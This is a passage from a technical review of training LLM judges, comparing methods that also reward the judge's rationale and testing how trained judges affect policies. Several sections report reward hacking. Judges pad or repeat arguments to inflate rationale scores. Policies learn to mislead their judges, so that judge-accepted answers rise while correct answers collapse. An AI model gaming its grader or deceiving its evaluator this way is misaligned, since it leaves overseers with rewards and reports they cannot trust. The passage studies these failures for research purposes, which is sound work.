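The first intervention is the easiest, but it can mislead. On an easy pair, a judge may be able to give the right verdict immediately and still change it if the rationale turns up an error. The intervention can also fail with models that always reason first. *SLMJury* (2026) compares verdicts given within 10 tokens with verdicts given after up to 8,192, and these models use up the 10 tokens before they reach a verdict. Yu and colleagues avoid this by making the model begin its answer immediately.

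In the other two, the experimenter would have to remove explicit statements of the verdict from the inserted rationale, since a judge might copy them. Inserted text may also differ from anything the judge would write. Macar and colleagues avoid this in reasoning models by removing a sentence, letting the model continue many times, and examining the continuations in which the sentence's content does not return. For a judge, the sentence might be "Response B is more comprehensive". If B wins just as often without it, that claim did not contribute to the verdict.

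The third intervention distinguishes two ways position could affect the verdict. A judge might choose the first response regardless of what it writes in its rationale, or it might begin the rationale by praising the first response and then base its verdict on that praise. In the second case, the verdict depends on the rationale, but the judge is still using a shortcut.

A judge's scores would also need their own scale. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence between p(k) and p(T) can reach 1 on a puzzle with many possible answers, where the right one may start with almost no probability. A judge undecided between two verdicts starts at 0.5, so the divergence can be at most 0.31. Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two answers, so their cut-off of 0.15 would be too strict for a judge. Comparing the trained judge with its starting model would make a cut-off unnecessary.

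## Training experiments that also reward the rationale

Several groups have based part of a judge's reward on the content of its rationale. Most also trained a second judge on the same data with only the verdict-match reward, so comparing the two judges shows the effect of rewarding the rationale.

### Three ways to combine the scores

In R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, a rollout receives a reward of 1 only if its verdict equals the label and a second model finds that its rationale matches a reference explanation. Otherwise it receives 0, even if the verdict is correct and only the rationale fails to match.

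Wang, Wang and colleagues keep the full point for a correct verdict and add a bonus:

R = 1 + λ × P if the verdict is correct, 0 if it is wrong, and −1 if the output format is invalid

The process reward P is 1 if the rationale's F1 score against a human critique of the same pair is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1.

Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply a rationale score by the verdict reward of 1 or 0. Their judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the rationale score is the average precision of its matches with the human reasons:

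AP = (sum of P@k over every position k that holds a matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human reason. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge lists five, of which two match. If the matches come first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If they come fourth and fifth, it is (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the decisive reasons first.

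The table gives the calculated GRPO advantages for a group of eight rollouts. Four have the wrong verdict, two have the right verdict with a flawed rationale, and two have the right verdict with a sound one. The calculation uses λ = 0.5, and in the last row flawed rationales score 0.1 and sound ones 0.5.

| Reward | Wrong verdict | Right verdict, flawed rationale | Right verdict, sound rationale |
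|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Bonus for the rationale | −0.96 | +0.58 | +1.35 |
| Both required | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Rationale score × verdict | −0.73 | −0.24 | +1.70 |

With the bonus, training still reinforces the lucky verdicts in this group, though less than the sound ones. With the other two rewards, it discourages them. Lai and colleagues used PPO, so their advantages differ, but the three kinds of rollout earn rewards in the same order. Unlike the verdict-match reward, all three rewards also give the judge something to learn from a group in which every verdict is correct, provided some rationales are better than others.

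A shortcut can persist under all of these rewards. A judge that picks the longer response and argues well for it earns the full reward whenever the longer response is better. In those cases, the judge loses reward for using the shortcut only if its rationale is worse as a result.

### Gains over verdict-only training

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B separately with R-Align and with the verdict-match reward, keeping all other settings the same. The arrow in the table points from the verdict-only judge to the R-Align judge.

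| Model | Benchmark | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 73.1 | 44.6 → 34.6 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 89.2 → 89.8 | 25.9 → 21.7 |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 63.7 → 63.6 | 47.4 → 34.9 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 46.9 → 29.2 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 → 92.0 | 29.0 → 14.6 |
| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.7 → 65.7 | 45.7 → 26.9 |

R-Align reduced spurious correctness (correct verdicts with the wrong reason) to below the untrained model's level in all six comparisons, so it more than reversed the harm from verdict-only training. For the 14B model on HelpSteer3, the rate was 40.0% before training and 29.2% after R-Align. Verdict accuracy hardly changed, except for the 14B judge on RewardBench 2.

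Wang, Liu and colleagues found much larger gains in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on HelpSteer3 with the same pipeline, changing only the reward:

| Test | 14B: verdict only | 14B: rationale × verdict | 30B: verdict only | 30B: rationale × verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| RM-Bench, code | 77.8 | 82.2 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 70.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |
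| JudgeBench, knowledge | 55.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench, code | 85.7 | 90.5 | 76.2 | 95.2 |

The overall gains on JudgeBench are 32 and 22 of its 350 pairs, well outside sampling error. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude from the code results that verdict-only training doesn't teach a judge a reliable notion of correct code. The jump from 76.2% to 95.2% is weak support for this because the test was apparently small. These code scores are all multiples of 1/42, which implies 42 pairs and a gain of eight. The gains of 3 to 4 points on RM-Bench's code section are smaller but appear in both models.

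The two judges earned almost the same verdict reward throughout training. The benefit of also rewarding the rationale appeared only on new material, as one would expect if the verdict-only judge had learned cues that work less well outside HelpSteer3. Verdict-only training had made the judge far more likely to give reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other. Such reasons fell to 0.05% when the rationale was rewarded too.

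The bonus used by Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a smaller gain. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 164,000 pairs and tested it on seven benchmarks.

| 7B judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward only | 71.3 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Bonus for the rationale | 73.8 | 57.6 | 63.4 |
| Bonus even when the verdict is wrong | 73.0 | 55.3 | 62.8 |

The means here are calculated from the seven benchmark scores. The paper reports a mean of 64.8 for the full method, but the seven scores average 63.4, which makes the gain 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The full method still beats the verdict-only judge on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.2 points.

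Wang, Wang and colleagues withhold the bonus when the verdict is wrong, because a wrong verdict almost always comes with a flawed rationale. They report that accuracy drops substantially without this rule, but the correction also weakens that claim, since the drop is 0.6 points. The correction also shows that much of their lead over earlier judges comes from sources other than the bonus. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge averages 57.6 on the same benchmarks, so the verdict-only control accounts for 4.0 of the 5.8 points between RM-R1 and the full method.

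### Predicting the reward where no critique exists

All three methods need something to compare the rationale with, but most preference collections have only labels. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write references for the training pairs, as it did for their benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead trained a small auxiliary model, which they call MetaRM, to predict the reward:

1. Before reinforcement learning, the judge writes several rationales for each HelpSteer3 pair. The program scores them against the human critiques using the bonus formula.
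2. MetaRM reads the question, both responses and the rationale, and learns to predict that score by minimising the squared error.
3. At each training step, the judge writes new rationales for pairs with and without human critiques. MetaRM first updates on the new rationales that have human critiques.
4. The updated MetaRM then scores the remaining rationales. If the verdict is correct, the rollout earns 1 plus however much the prediction exceeds 1. If the verdict is wrong, it earns 0.

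The third step is needed because the judge's writing changes during training. A MetaRM trained once and then frozen started out about as accurate as one updated at every step, but it became steadily less accurate as the judge's rationales diverged from those it had learned from. The updated version stayed accurate and produced better judges. In this comparison, they matched a judge trained with human critiques for all the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues caution that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not suit populations with different preferences.

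A simpler method is to give the bonus only on pairs with critiques and the plain verdict reward on the rest, but this did worse than using the plain reward everywhere. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the worse result to conflicting signals. Judging by the table of advantages, the conflict could arise because the same vague rationale would earn a smaller advantage on a HelpSteer3 pair than on a pair from another source.

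The method makes training moderately slower and adds fees for GPT-5 mini, which compares the rationales with the human critiques. When the program scores rationales while the judge is still writing others, one training step takes 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7B judge, and 766 seconds instead of 655 for a 32-billion-parameter judge.

### Scoring a rationale without a reference

Sun, Bai and colleagues avoid references altogether. Their method, DECERT, turns their three checks on a rationale into scores between 0 and 1:

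- Soundness measures whether the claims are true and follow from one another. A claim scores only as high as the weakest claim it rests on, and each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, takes the score of its worst claim.
- Coverage measures how many of the important differences the rationale addresses. GPT-4o mini lists up to six of these for each pair.
- Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Any criterion that the rationale leaves open counts against it.

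For coding questions, decision support uses weights of 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a judge prefers A and its verified claims favour A on correctness and instructions but settle nothing else, the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score is (1 + 0.30)/2 = 0.65. If the claims favour A on correctness and settle nothing else, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score is 0.40.

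The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so one very low score lowers it sharply. In an example from the paper, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gives 6.62 hours, while Response B converts units incorrectly and gives about five minutes. Two sampled rationales end in a verdict for A. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.981. The other describes B's five minutes as factually correct and bases its verdict mostly on A's presentation. It scores 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1.0 for decision support, for an overall quality of 0.488.

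DECERT doesn't use reinforcement learning. For each pair, Sun, Bai and colleagues sample three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They rank judgments with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones, and break ties by the quality of the rationale. They first train the judge to imitate the best judgments, then use DPO to train it on about 8,000 pairs of better and worse judgments. In about 3,000 of these pairs, both verdicts are correct and only the rationales differ in quality. Their control uses the same source data but selects judgments by verdict alone.

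| Judge | RM-Bench: accuracy | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 63.3 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DECERT | 67.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 73.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, DECERT | 76.2 | 52.0 |

DECERT leads in all four comparisons, although the JudgeBench gains are only 12 and 13 pairs. The result also looks fragile, because when Sun, Bai and colleagues replaced the geometric mean with an ordinary average, the share of RM-Bench pairs judged correctly in both orders fell from 52.9% to 43.0%. The verdict-only Llama judge had 46.7%, so with the ordinary average the rationale scores seem to have made the judge worse. Either the formula matters a great deal or scores vary widely between training runs, and with a single run of each version we can't tell which.

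### Rewarding the judge's own solution

A judge can also fail by not using what it knows. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model misjudges responses to a question that it can answer correctly itself, which they call the solve-to-judge gap. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gap averaged 37.3% over three collections of questions; random guessing would give 50%. When the prompt included the correct answer, the models they tested judged about 95% of pairs of responses correctly. They attribute the gap to the models solving problems less well when they are judging than when they only have to answer.

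Their remedy is to have the judge write its own solution before it compares the responses, and to reward both parts:

R = 0.5 if the verdict is correct + 0.5 if the judge's own solution is good

For mathematics and factual questions, a program checks the solution against the known answer. For subjective tasks, a separate reward model scores the judge's answer and the two responses. The judge earns the second half of the reward if its answer scores above the midpoint between the two responses. If the reward model scores the worse response higher, the judge is rewarded only for its verdict on that pair.

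Sun, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs this way. They report that the gap shrank by 16.2% relative to the starting model, compared with 6.9% when they rewarded only the verdict. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. It rose most on PPE Correctness, whose questions have checkable answers, from 56.7% to 65.5%. On PPE Preference, which consists of human choices, it rose from 60.4% to 64.3%, slightly below the 65.2% scored by the RM-R1 judge built on the same base model.

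Unlike the others, this reward adds its two halves together, so a rollout with a wrong solution and a verdict that is right by luck earns 0.5, as does one with a right solution and a wrong verdict. Sun, Yu and colleagues describe the reward as linking solving to judging, but the formula has no term for the link. The judge has to learn that a correct solution helps it pick the right response. It could plausibly learn this for mathematics, where comparing final answers is enough, but that is much less certain for creative writing.

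### How good are the graders?

A rationale reward is only as good as the model that assigns it, and the models used in training are weaker than those used for testing. Gemini 3 Pro would have been too expensive to call for every rollout, so Lai and colleagues compared four open models with it. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with Gemini most closely. Its F1 score was 90.7 on RewardBench 2, but only 83.5 on HelpSteer3 and 84.3 on PPE-Preference. Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, which had reproduced 42 of their 49 hand labels. In both cases a noticeable share of rollouts probably receives the wrong reward for its rationale, though this is a smaller problem than rewarding every verdict that is correct by luck.

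Sun, Bai and colleagues tested their scores by damaging 2,000 judgments in known ways and checking whether the combined score dropped. It dropped for 92.0% of judgments with a reversed verdict and 89.5% of those with invented evidence, but for only 67.4% of those with a key issue removed. It also dropped for 16.5% of judgments with an added true advantage of the losing response, and for 20.5% of those with added details that were true but irrelevant. Training a judge on these scores therefore slightly discourages fair concessions.

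Coverage is also the weak point because the lists of issues it is measured against are incomplete. On 500 examples with human-annotated issues, GPT-4o mini's lists recovered 29% of the issues and GPT-4o's recovered 30%. Sun, Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that the cheaper model is good enough. But both models miss most of what the annotators considered important, so a rationale that makes exactly the annotators' points could score poorly. Removing the references saves money, but rationales are then scored against issues selected by a model.

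### Whether the trained measure is also the tested one

R-Align's large drop in spurious correctness is less impressive because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both its training and its test. A judge could lower its spurious correctness by learning to emphasise whatever Gemini emphasises. This is less of a worry on HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments.

The creative-writing test by Wang, Liu and colleagues is a better check because it lies outside the training data. DECERT provides another, since its judge was not trained on human reasons. Sun, Bai and colleagues scored that judge on HelpSteer3 with average precision, which is stricter than the average share of reasons recovered, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

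| Test | Starting model | Control | With rationale training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues: creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Sun, Bai and colleagues: HelpSteer3 | 0.206 | 0.221 | 0.262 |

On the judge's training data, the rationale reward raised the score 0.121 above the starting model's. On creative writing the gain was only 0.014, but verdict-only training had lowered the score there by 0.071, so the reward still made a clear difference, mostly by preventing a loss. DECERT's control still selects judgments partly by rationale quality and leaves out only the pairs in which both verdicts are correct, so the rise from 0.221 to 0.262 measures the effect of those pairs alone. The gain is modest, and the training did not target this measure.

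Verdict accuracy on unrelated benchmarks is the test least open to this objection. Multiplying the scores raised it most, by 2 to 9 points. DECERT gained about 3 to 4 points and the bonus about 2, while R-Align gained almost nothing on five of its six comparisons. The studies use different starting models, data and benchmarks, so this ordering doesn't show which reward is best.

### New shortcuts

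A judge can learn to exploit a rationale reward as well as a verdict reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored rationales by recall, the share of human arguments that the judge mentions. Recall had been the most accurate measure on their hand-labelled set, matching 93.9% of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all arguments. But in training, the judge learned to produce too many arguments so that some would match, and its reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. The researchers then switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes arguments that match nothing.

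The judge also learned to exploit the F1 score. With longer training, it began to repeat the same argument, and its outputs became very long. The rationale reward climbed unreasonably while the verdict reward declined. The researchers then changed the grader's instructions so that it first checks for repetition. This fixes one exploit, and it depended on someone noticing that the two rewards had moved in opposite directions.

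Average precision may be open to the first of these exploits. Adding a reason to the end of the list raises the score if the reason matches and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues fix the number of reasons in testing but not in training. Under R-Align's grader, too, a judge should lose little by adding true but minor points. In DECERT, by contrast, an extra claim can lower soundness but cannot raise it. DECERT's judge also learns from a fixed set of scored judgments rather than training directly against its graders, so it has no opportunity to find their weaknesses by trial and error over thousands of steps.

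When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the rationale, the judge failed in a different way, giving verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. They don't report how often this happened, but it clearly happened because the verdict no longer affected the reward. Adding a reward for agreement between rationale and verdict, like the one used for computer-use critics, would address the inconsistency but would not make the verdict correct. Multiplying the rationale score by the verdict reward addresses both problems as long as the rationale score is above zero.

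### Effects on response order

Better rationales could make a judge less dependent on the order of the responses, because a specific claim about an error stays true when the responses are swapped. Sun, Bai and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The judges they tested included the released 8B judge from R-Align, and the R-Align paper itself has no swap test. The table gives percentages.

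| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Consistency | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 63.9 | 61.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama, imitation stage only | 70.1 | 67.6 | 54.1 |
| Llama, full DECERT | 73.0 | 74.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.2 | 67.9 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, imitation stage only | 68.5 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen, full DECERT | 71.5 | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| R-Align, 8B | 70.4 | 72.2 | 56.7 |

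Consistency rose by about 13 points for both DECERT judges, about as much as with J4R's method, although DECERT never shows the judge a pair in both orders. Sun, Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to rationale supervision alone. Their table can't establish this, because it compares the trained judges with untrained models and omits the verdict-only control. For Qwen, nearly all of the improvement came in the DPO stage, which trains on correct verdicts as well as better rationales.

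The RM-Bench results allow a rough comparison with the control, the verdict-only Llama judge. If accuracy is about the same in both response orders, the control was right in only one order on about 33% of pairs and the DECERT judge on about 28%. Rationale training therefore seems to reduce order dependence by about 5 points, much less than the 13 points measured against an untrained model.

The evidence for R-Align is even weaker. Its judge was 4.3 points more consistent than untrained Qwen3-8B, but the verdict-match reward alone reduced flips by 4.5 to 7.4 points in the J1 and J4R experiments. Wang, Wang and colleagues; Wang, Liu and colleagues; and Sun, Yu and colleagues include no swap test in their main results.

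## What happens when these judges train other models

The tests so far use responses that already exist. When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, called the policy, the policy learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. A flaw that affects few benchmark pairs can then affect much of what the policy writes. For example, a judge that picks the longer answer when it is uncertain may lose only a few points on a benchmark, but a policy trained on its verdicts can earn reward by writing longer answers.

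Researchers test a judge for shortcuts by training a policy on its verdicts and measuring the policy's quality another way, with answer keys or a different judge. If the reward rises while quality falls, the judge has a flaw that the policy has learned to exploit. Researchers have to read the policy's answers to identify the flaw, because a preference for long answers and a preference for confident wording would produce the same pattern. If the judge favors one position in the comparison, the reward becomes less informative, but the policy can't exploit this because it doesn't choose its position.

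### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly equal benchmark scores, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*. They score 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3 and differ by no more than 0.6 points on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. Each judge then supervised its own copy of a Qwen3-8B policy, trained with PPO as follows:

1. The policy responds to a prompt from a collection of real user conversations.
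2. The judge compares this response with a reference response that another model, STEP3-VL-10B, wrote in advance.
3. The policy earns +1 if the judge prefers its response and −1 if not.
4. A response that is much longer than the reference earns −1 whatever the verdict. The limit is 60% longer for short references and 40% for long ones.

The policy's reward rose steadily under both judges. Its average score on separate benchmarks kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under the Reward Reasoning Model. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to the Reward Reasoning Model's higher rate of spurious correctness (59.0% on HelpSteer3, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B).

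The two judges differ in many other ways, so comparing them shows only an association. The Reward Reasoning Model judge is more than twice as large as Qwen3-14B, has a different starting model, and went through verdict-match training, which Qwen3-14B did not. The 7-billion-parameter version of the Reward Reasoning Model strongly preferred one slot, and Lai and colleagues don't report which slot held the policy's response. The length limit rules out very long answers as the explanation, but moderately longer answers or some other cue could still be responsible.

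### How well the fidelity score predicts the outcome

They also compared a larger set of judges, relating each judge's benchmark results to the average score its trained policy earned on eight benchmarks. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the judge gives a correct verdict and a matching rationale. The table shows the published correlations, then the same correlations calculated without the Reward Reasoning Model judge.

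| Correlation with the policy's average score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, published | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score, published | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy, six remaining judges | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Fidelity score, six remaining judges | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Accuracy looks like a poor predictor mainly because of one judge. Without that judge, the fidelity score still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but six judges from only two starting models are too few to be confident about the difference.

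Lai and colleagues don't state the average score of the policy that collapsed. All three published correlations for accuracy can be reproduced if the comparison covers seven judges and that policy averaged about 54.8. That would be below the other six policies, which averaged 57.6 or more, but slightly above the 53.9 that Qwen3-8B scored before training. The policy may have improved at first and then collapsed, or the correlations may use a checkpoint from before the worst of the collapse.

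### Judges that differ only in their reward

The six remaining judges allow a better-controlled test. They are three versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B: one without judge training, one after verdict-only training, and one after R-Align training, which also requires the rationale to match a reference. All six judges trained the same policy model, Qwen3-8B. The table splits the eight benchmarks into five with checkable answers (two years of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and IFBench) and three graded by a language model (WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge). The mean for each group is calculated from its benchmark scores.

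| Judge that supplied the reward | Checkable answers | Graded by a model | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
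| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

Verdict-only training barely changed how useful the judge was overall. Policies trained with R-Align judges scored higher than those trained with verdict-only judges, by 2.1 points with 8-billion-parameter judges and 2.3 with 14-billion-parameter judges. The lead varied by benchmark. With the 8B judges, R-Align's policy scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2025 but 3.4 lower on IFBench and 3.3 lower on MultiChallenge. Each policy appears to come from a single training run.

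These results also count against the strongest form of Lai and colleagues' claim, that high spurious correctness rates "directly drive policy degeneration". Verdict-only training clearly raised the 14B judge's rate, and *RightDiff* (2026) reports a sharp rise after the same kind of training. But the policy that the 14B judge trained was no worse than the one the original model trained.

Every policy scored lower after training than before on the benchmarks with checkable answers. R-Align made the drop smaller, but all the overall improvement comes from the three benchmarks that a model grades. Lai and colleagues describe this as the usual trade-off of training for human preferences. It could also mean that a policy trained to satisfy one judge has partly learned to satisfy judges in general.

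### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clear case of that. They used a fixed stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, to label the training data and to evaluate the finished policies. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict the scores. Judges without reasoning output the score directly, while judges with reasoning first learned to imitate the stronger judge's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO.

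The GRPO reward is (81 − e²)/81, where e is the difference between the predicted and the true score. An invalid output earns −1. A judge off by one point earns 0.99, and one off by three earns 0.89. The reward gives partial credit but, like the verdict-match reward, does not depend on the rationale. Liu and colleagues also trained judges by GRPO alone, without the imitation stage, and these are the most similar to the verdict-trained judges in earlier sections.

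The judges then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. The table shows each judge's agreement with the stronger judge (Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect) and whether the stronger judge's scores for the policies kept rising.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies kept improving? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each question | 89.7 | No |
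| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Yes |

Policies easily exploited the judges that did not reason. Their reward from these judges approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from the stronger judge fell. A larger judge delayed this but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty on the policy did not prevent it either.

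The two 4B reasoning judges are more closely matched than Lai and colleagues' two judges, because they share a starting model and a source of labels. Their agreement scores differ by only 0.8 points, yet policies trained against the GRPO-only judge exploited it, while those trained against the other kept improving. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge needs access to the stronger judge's reasoning, and that supervising the process may matter more than supervising the outcome.

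The high scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one policy, a Llama model trained by the 4B judge, and found that it consistently earned its scores by misleading the judge instead of answering well. Its late gains therefore probably reflect little real improvement. Changing the stronger judge's instructions to guard against such misleading answers did not help.

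The outputs also misled a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a different benchmark, the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, placing the policy above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well there. In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, another Llama policy reached similar scores by similar means.

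A judge that imitated the stronger judge's reasoning may have learned its errors too. A policy that exploits the small judge would then also raise its score from the large one. A judge trained only with GRPO would have different weaknesses, and the stronger judge could detect a policy that exploited them. The imitation stage may therefore have made exploitation harder to detect without preventing it. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but it would explain why judges with nearly equal agreement led to such different curves.

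### The same test with an answer key

Checking the policy's answers against known ones avoids relying on a fallible evaluator. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. An off-the-shelf judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer and decided whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "Yes" over "No". The table shows results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

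| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts (%) | Solutions that are correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 |

None of these judges had gone through verdict-match training, so a policy can exploit a judge without it.

Wang also ran the same training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points this way, while its average accuracy under the judges rose by at most 3.7 points at any checkpoint, so the judges caused that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so its flat score under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge.

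### Surface habits in an Indian-language model

In October 2026 the Indian company Gnani.AI described the habits a policy acquired while training against a judge. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, used GRPO to train the judge from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The judge scores two responses for helpfulness and then has to rank them.

The reward gives the judge 4 points for a correct ranking, deducts points when its scores are far from the label or contradict its own ranking, and deducts 8 points for an unreadable verdict. In 78% of groups, all sampled rankings agreed, but the judge could still learn from the score penalties. During training, it saw every pair in both orders. It scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge with 235 billion parameters, but Raj and colleagues did not check it against human preferences in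 Indian languages.

They also removed the effect of the order in which responses were shown from the policy's reward. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the judge compared each one with its two neighbors in a ring. Every response appeared once first and once second, so a constant preference for either position cancelled out.

The policy improved on several benchmarks, including by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, but got worse in two ways:

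- On questions whose answer is a short phrase from a given text, it lost 24 to 38 points of F1, a measure of word overlap. It still included the right phrase about as often, but wrapped it in a sentence. If it surrounds a correct three-word answer with 12 extra words, only 3 of its 15 words match and F1 falls from 1 to 0.33.
- When asked to translate into English, it often copied the Indian-language source. The share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%.

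A judge that favors fuller, more conversational answers would likely encourage the first habit. Raj and colleagues did not test the judge for that preference, so it is only inferred from the policy's outputs. The second habit is harder to trace to the judge, because a related model, trained on tasks with verifiable rewards and without this judge, also often failed to answer in the requested language. Its share of English answers to questions in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

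Other parts of the reward can cause damage that looks as if the judge caused it. In one run, Raj and colleagues added a bonus for short reasoning, which made the policy's hidden reasoning shrink from an average of 6,020 characters to none. The judge had no access to the reasoning, and its scores for the policy's answers improved while the reasoning shrank.

Distillation recovered 81% of the policy's losses across six benchmarks. It trained the policy to match the word-by-word probabilities of its earlier version, from before the judge's influence. The policy kept all of its gain on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but lost 2.6 points on the instruction-following test IFEval. Averaging the policy's parameters with those of the earlier version took less computation, but recovered only 41% of the loss on short-answer questions, compared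 with 84% for distillation. Moving the parameters further in the direction they had moved during training against the judge increased the loss by about a third.
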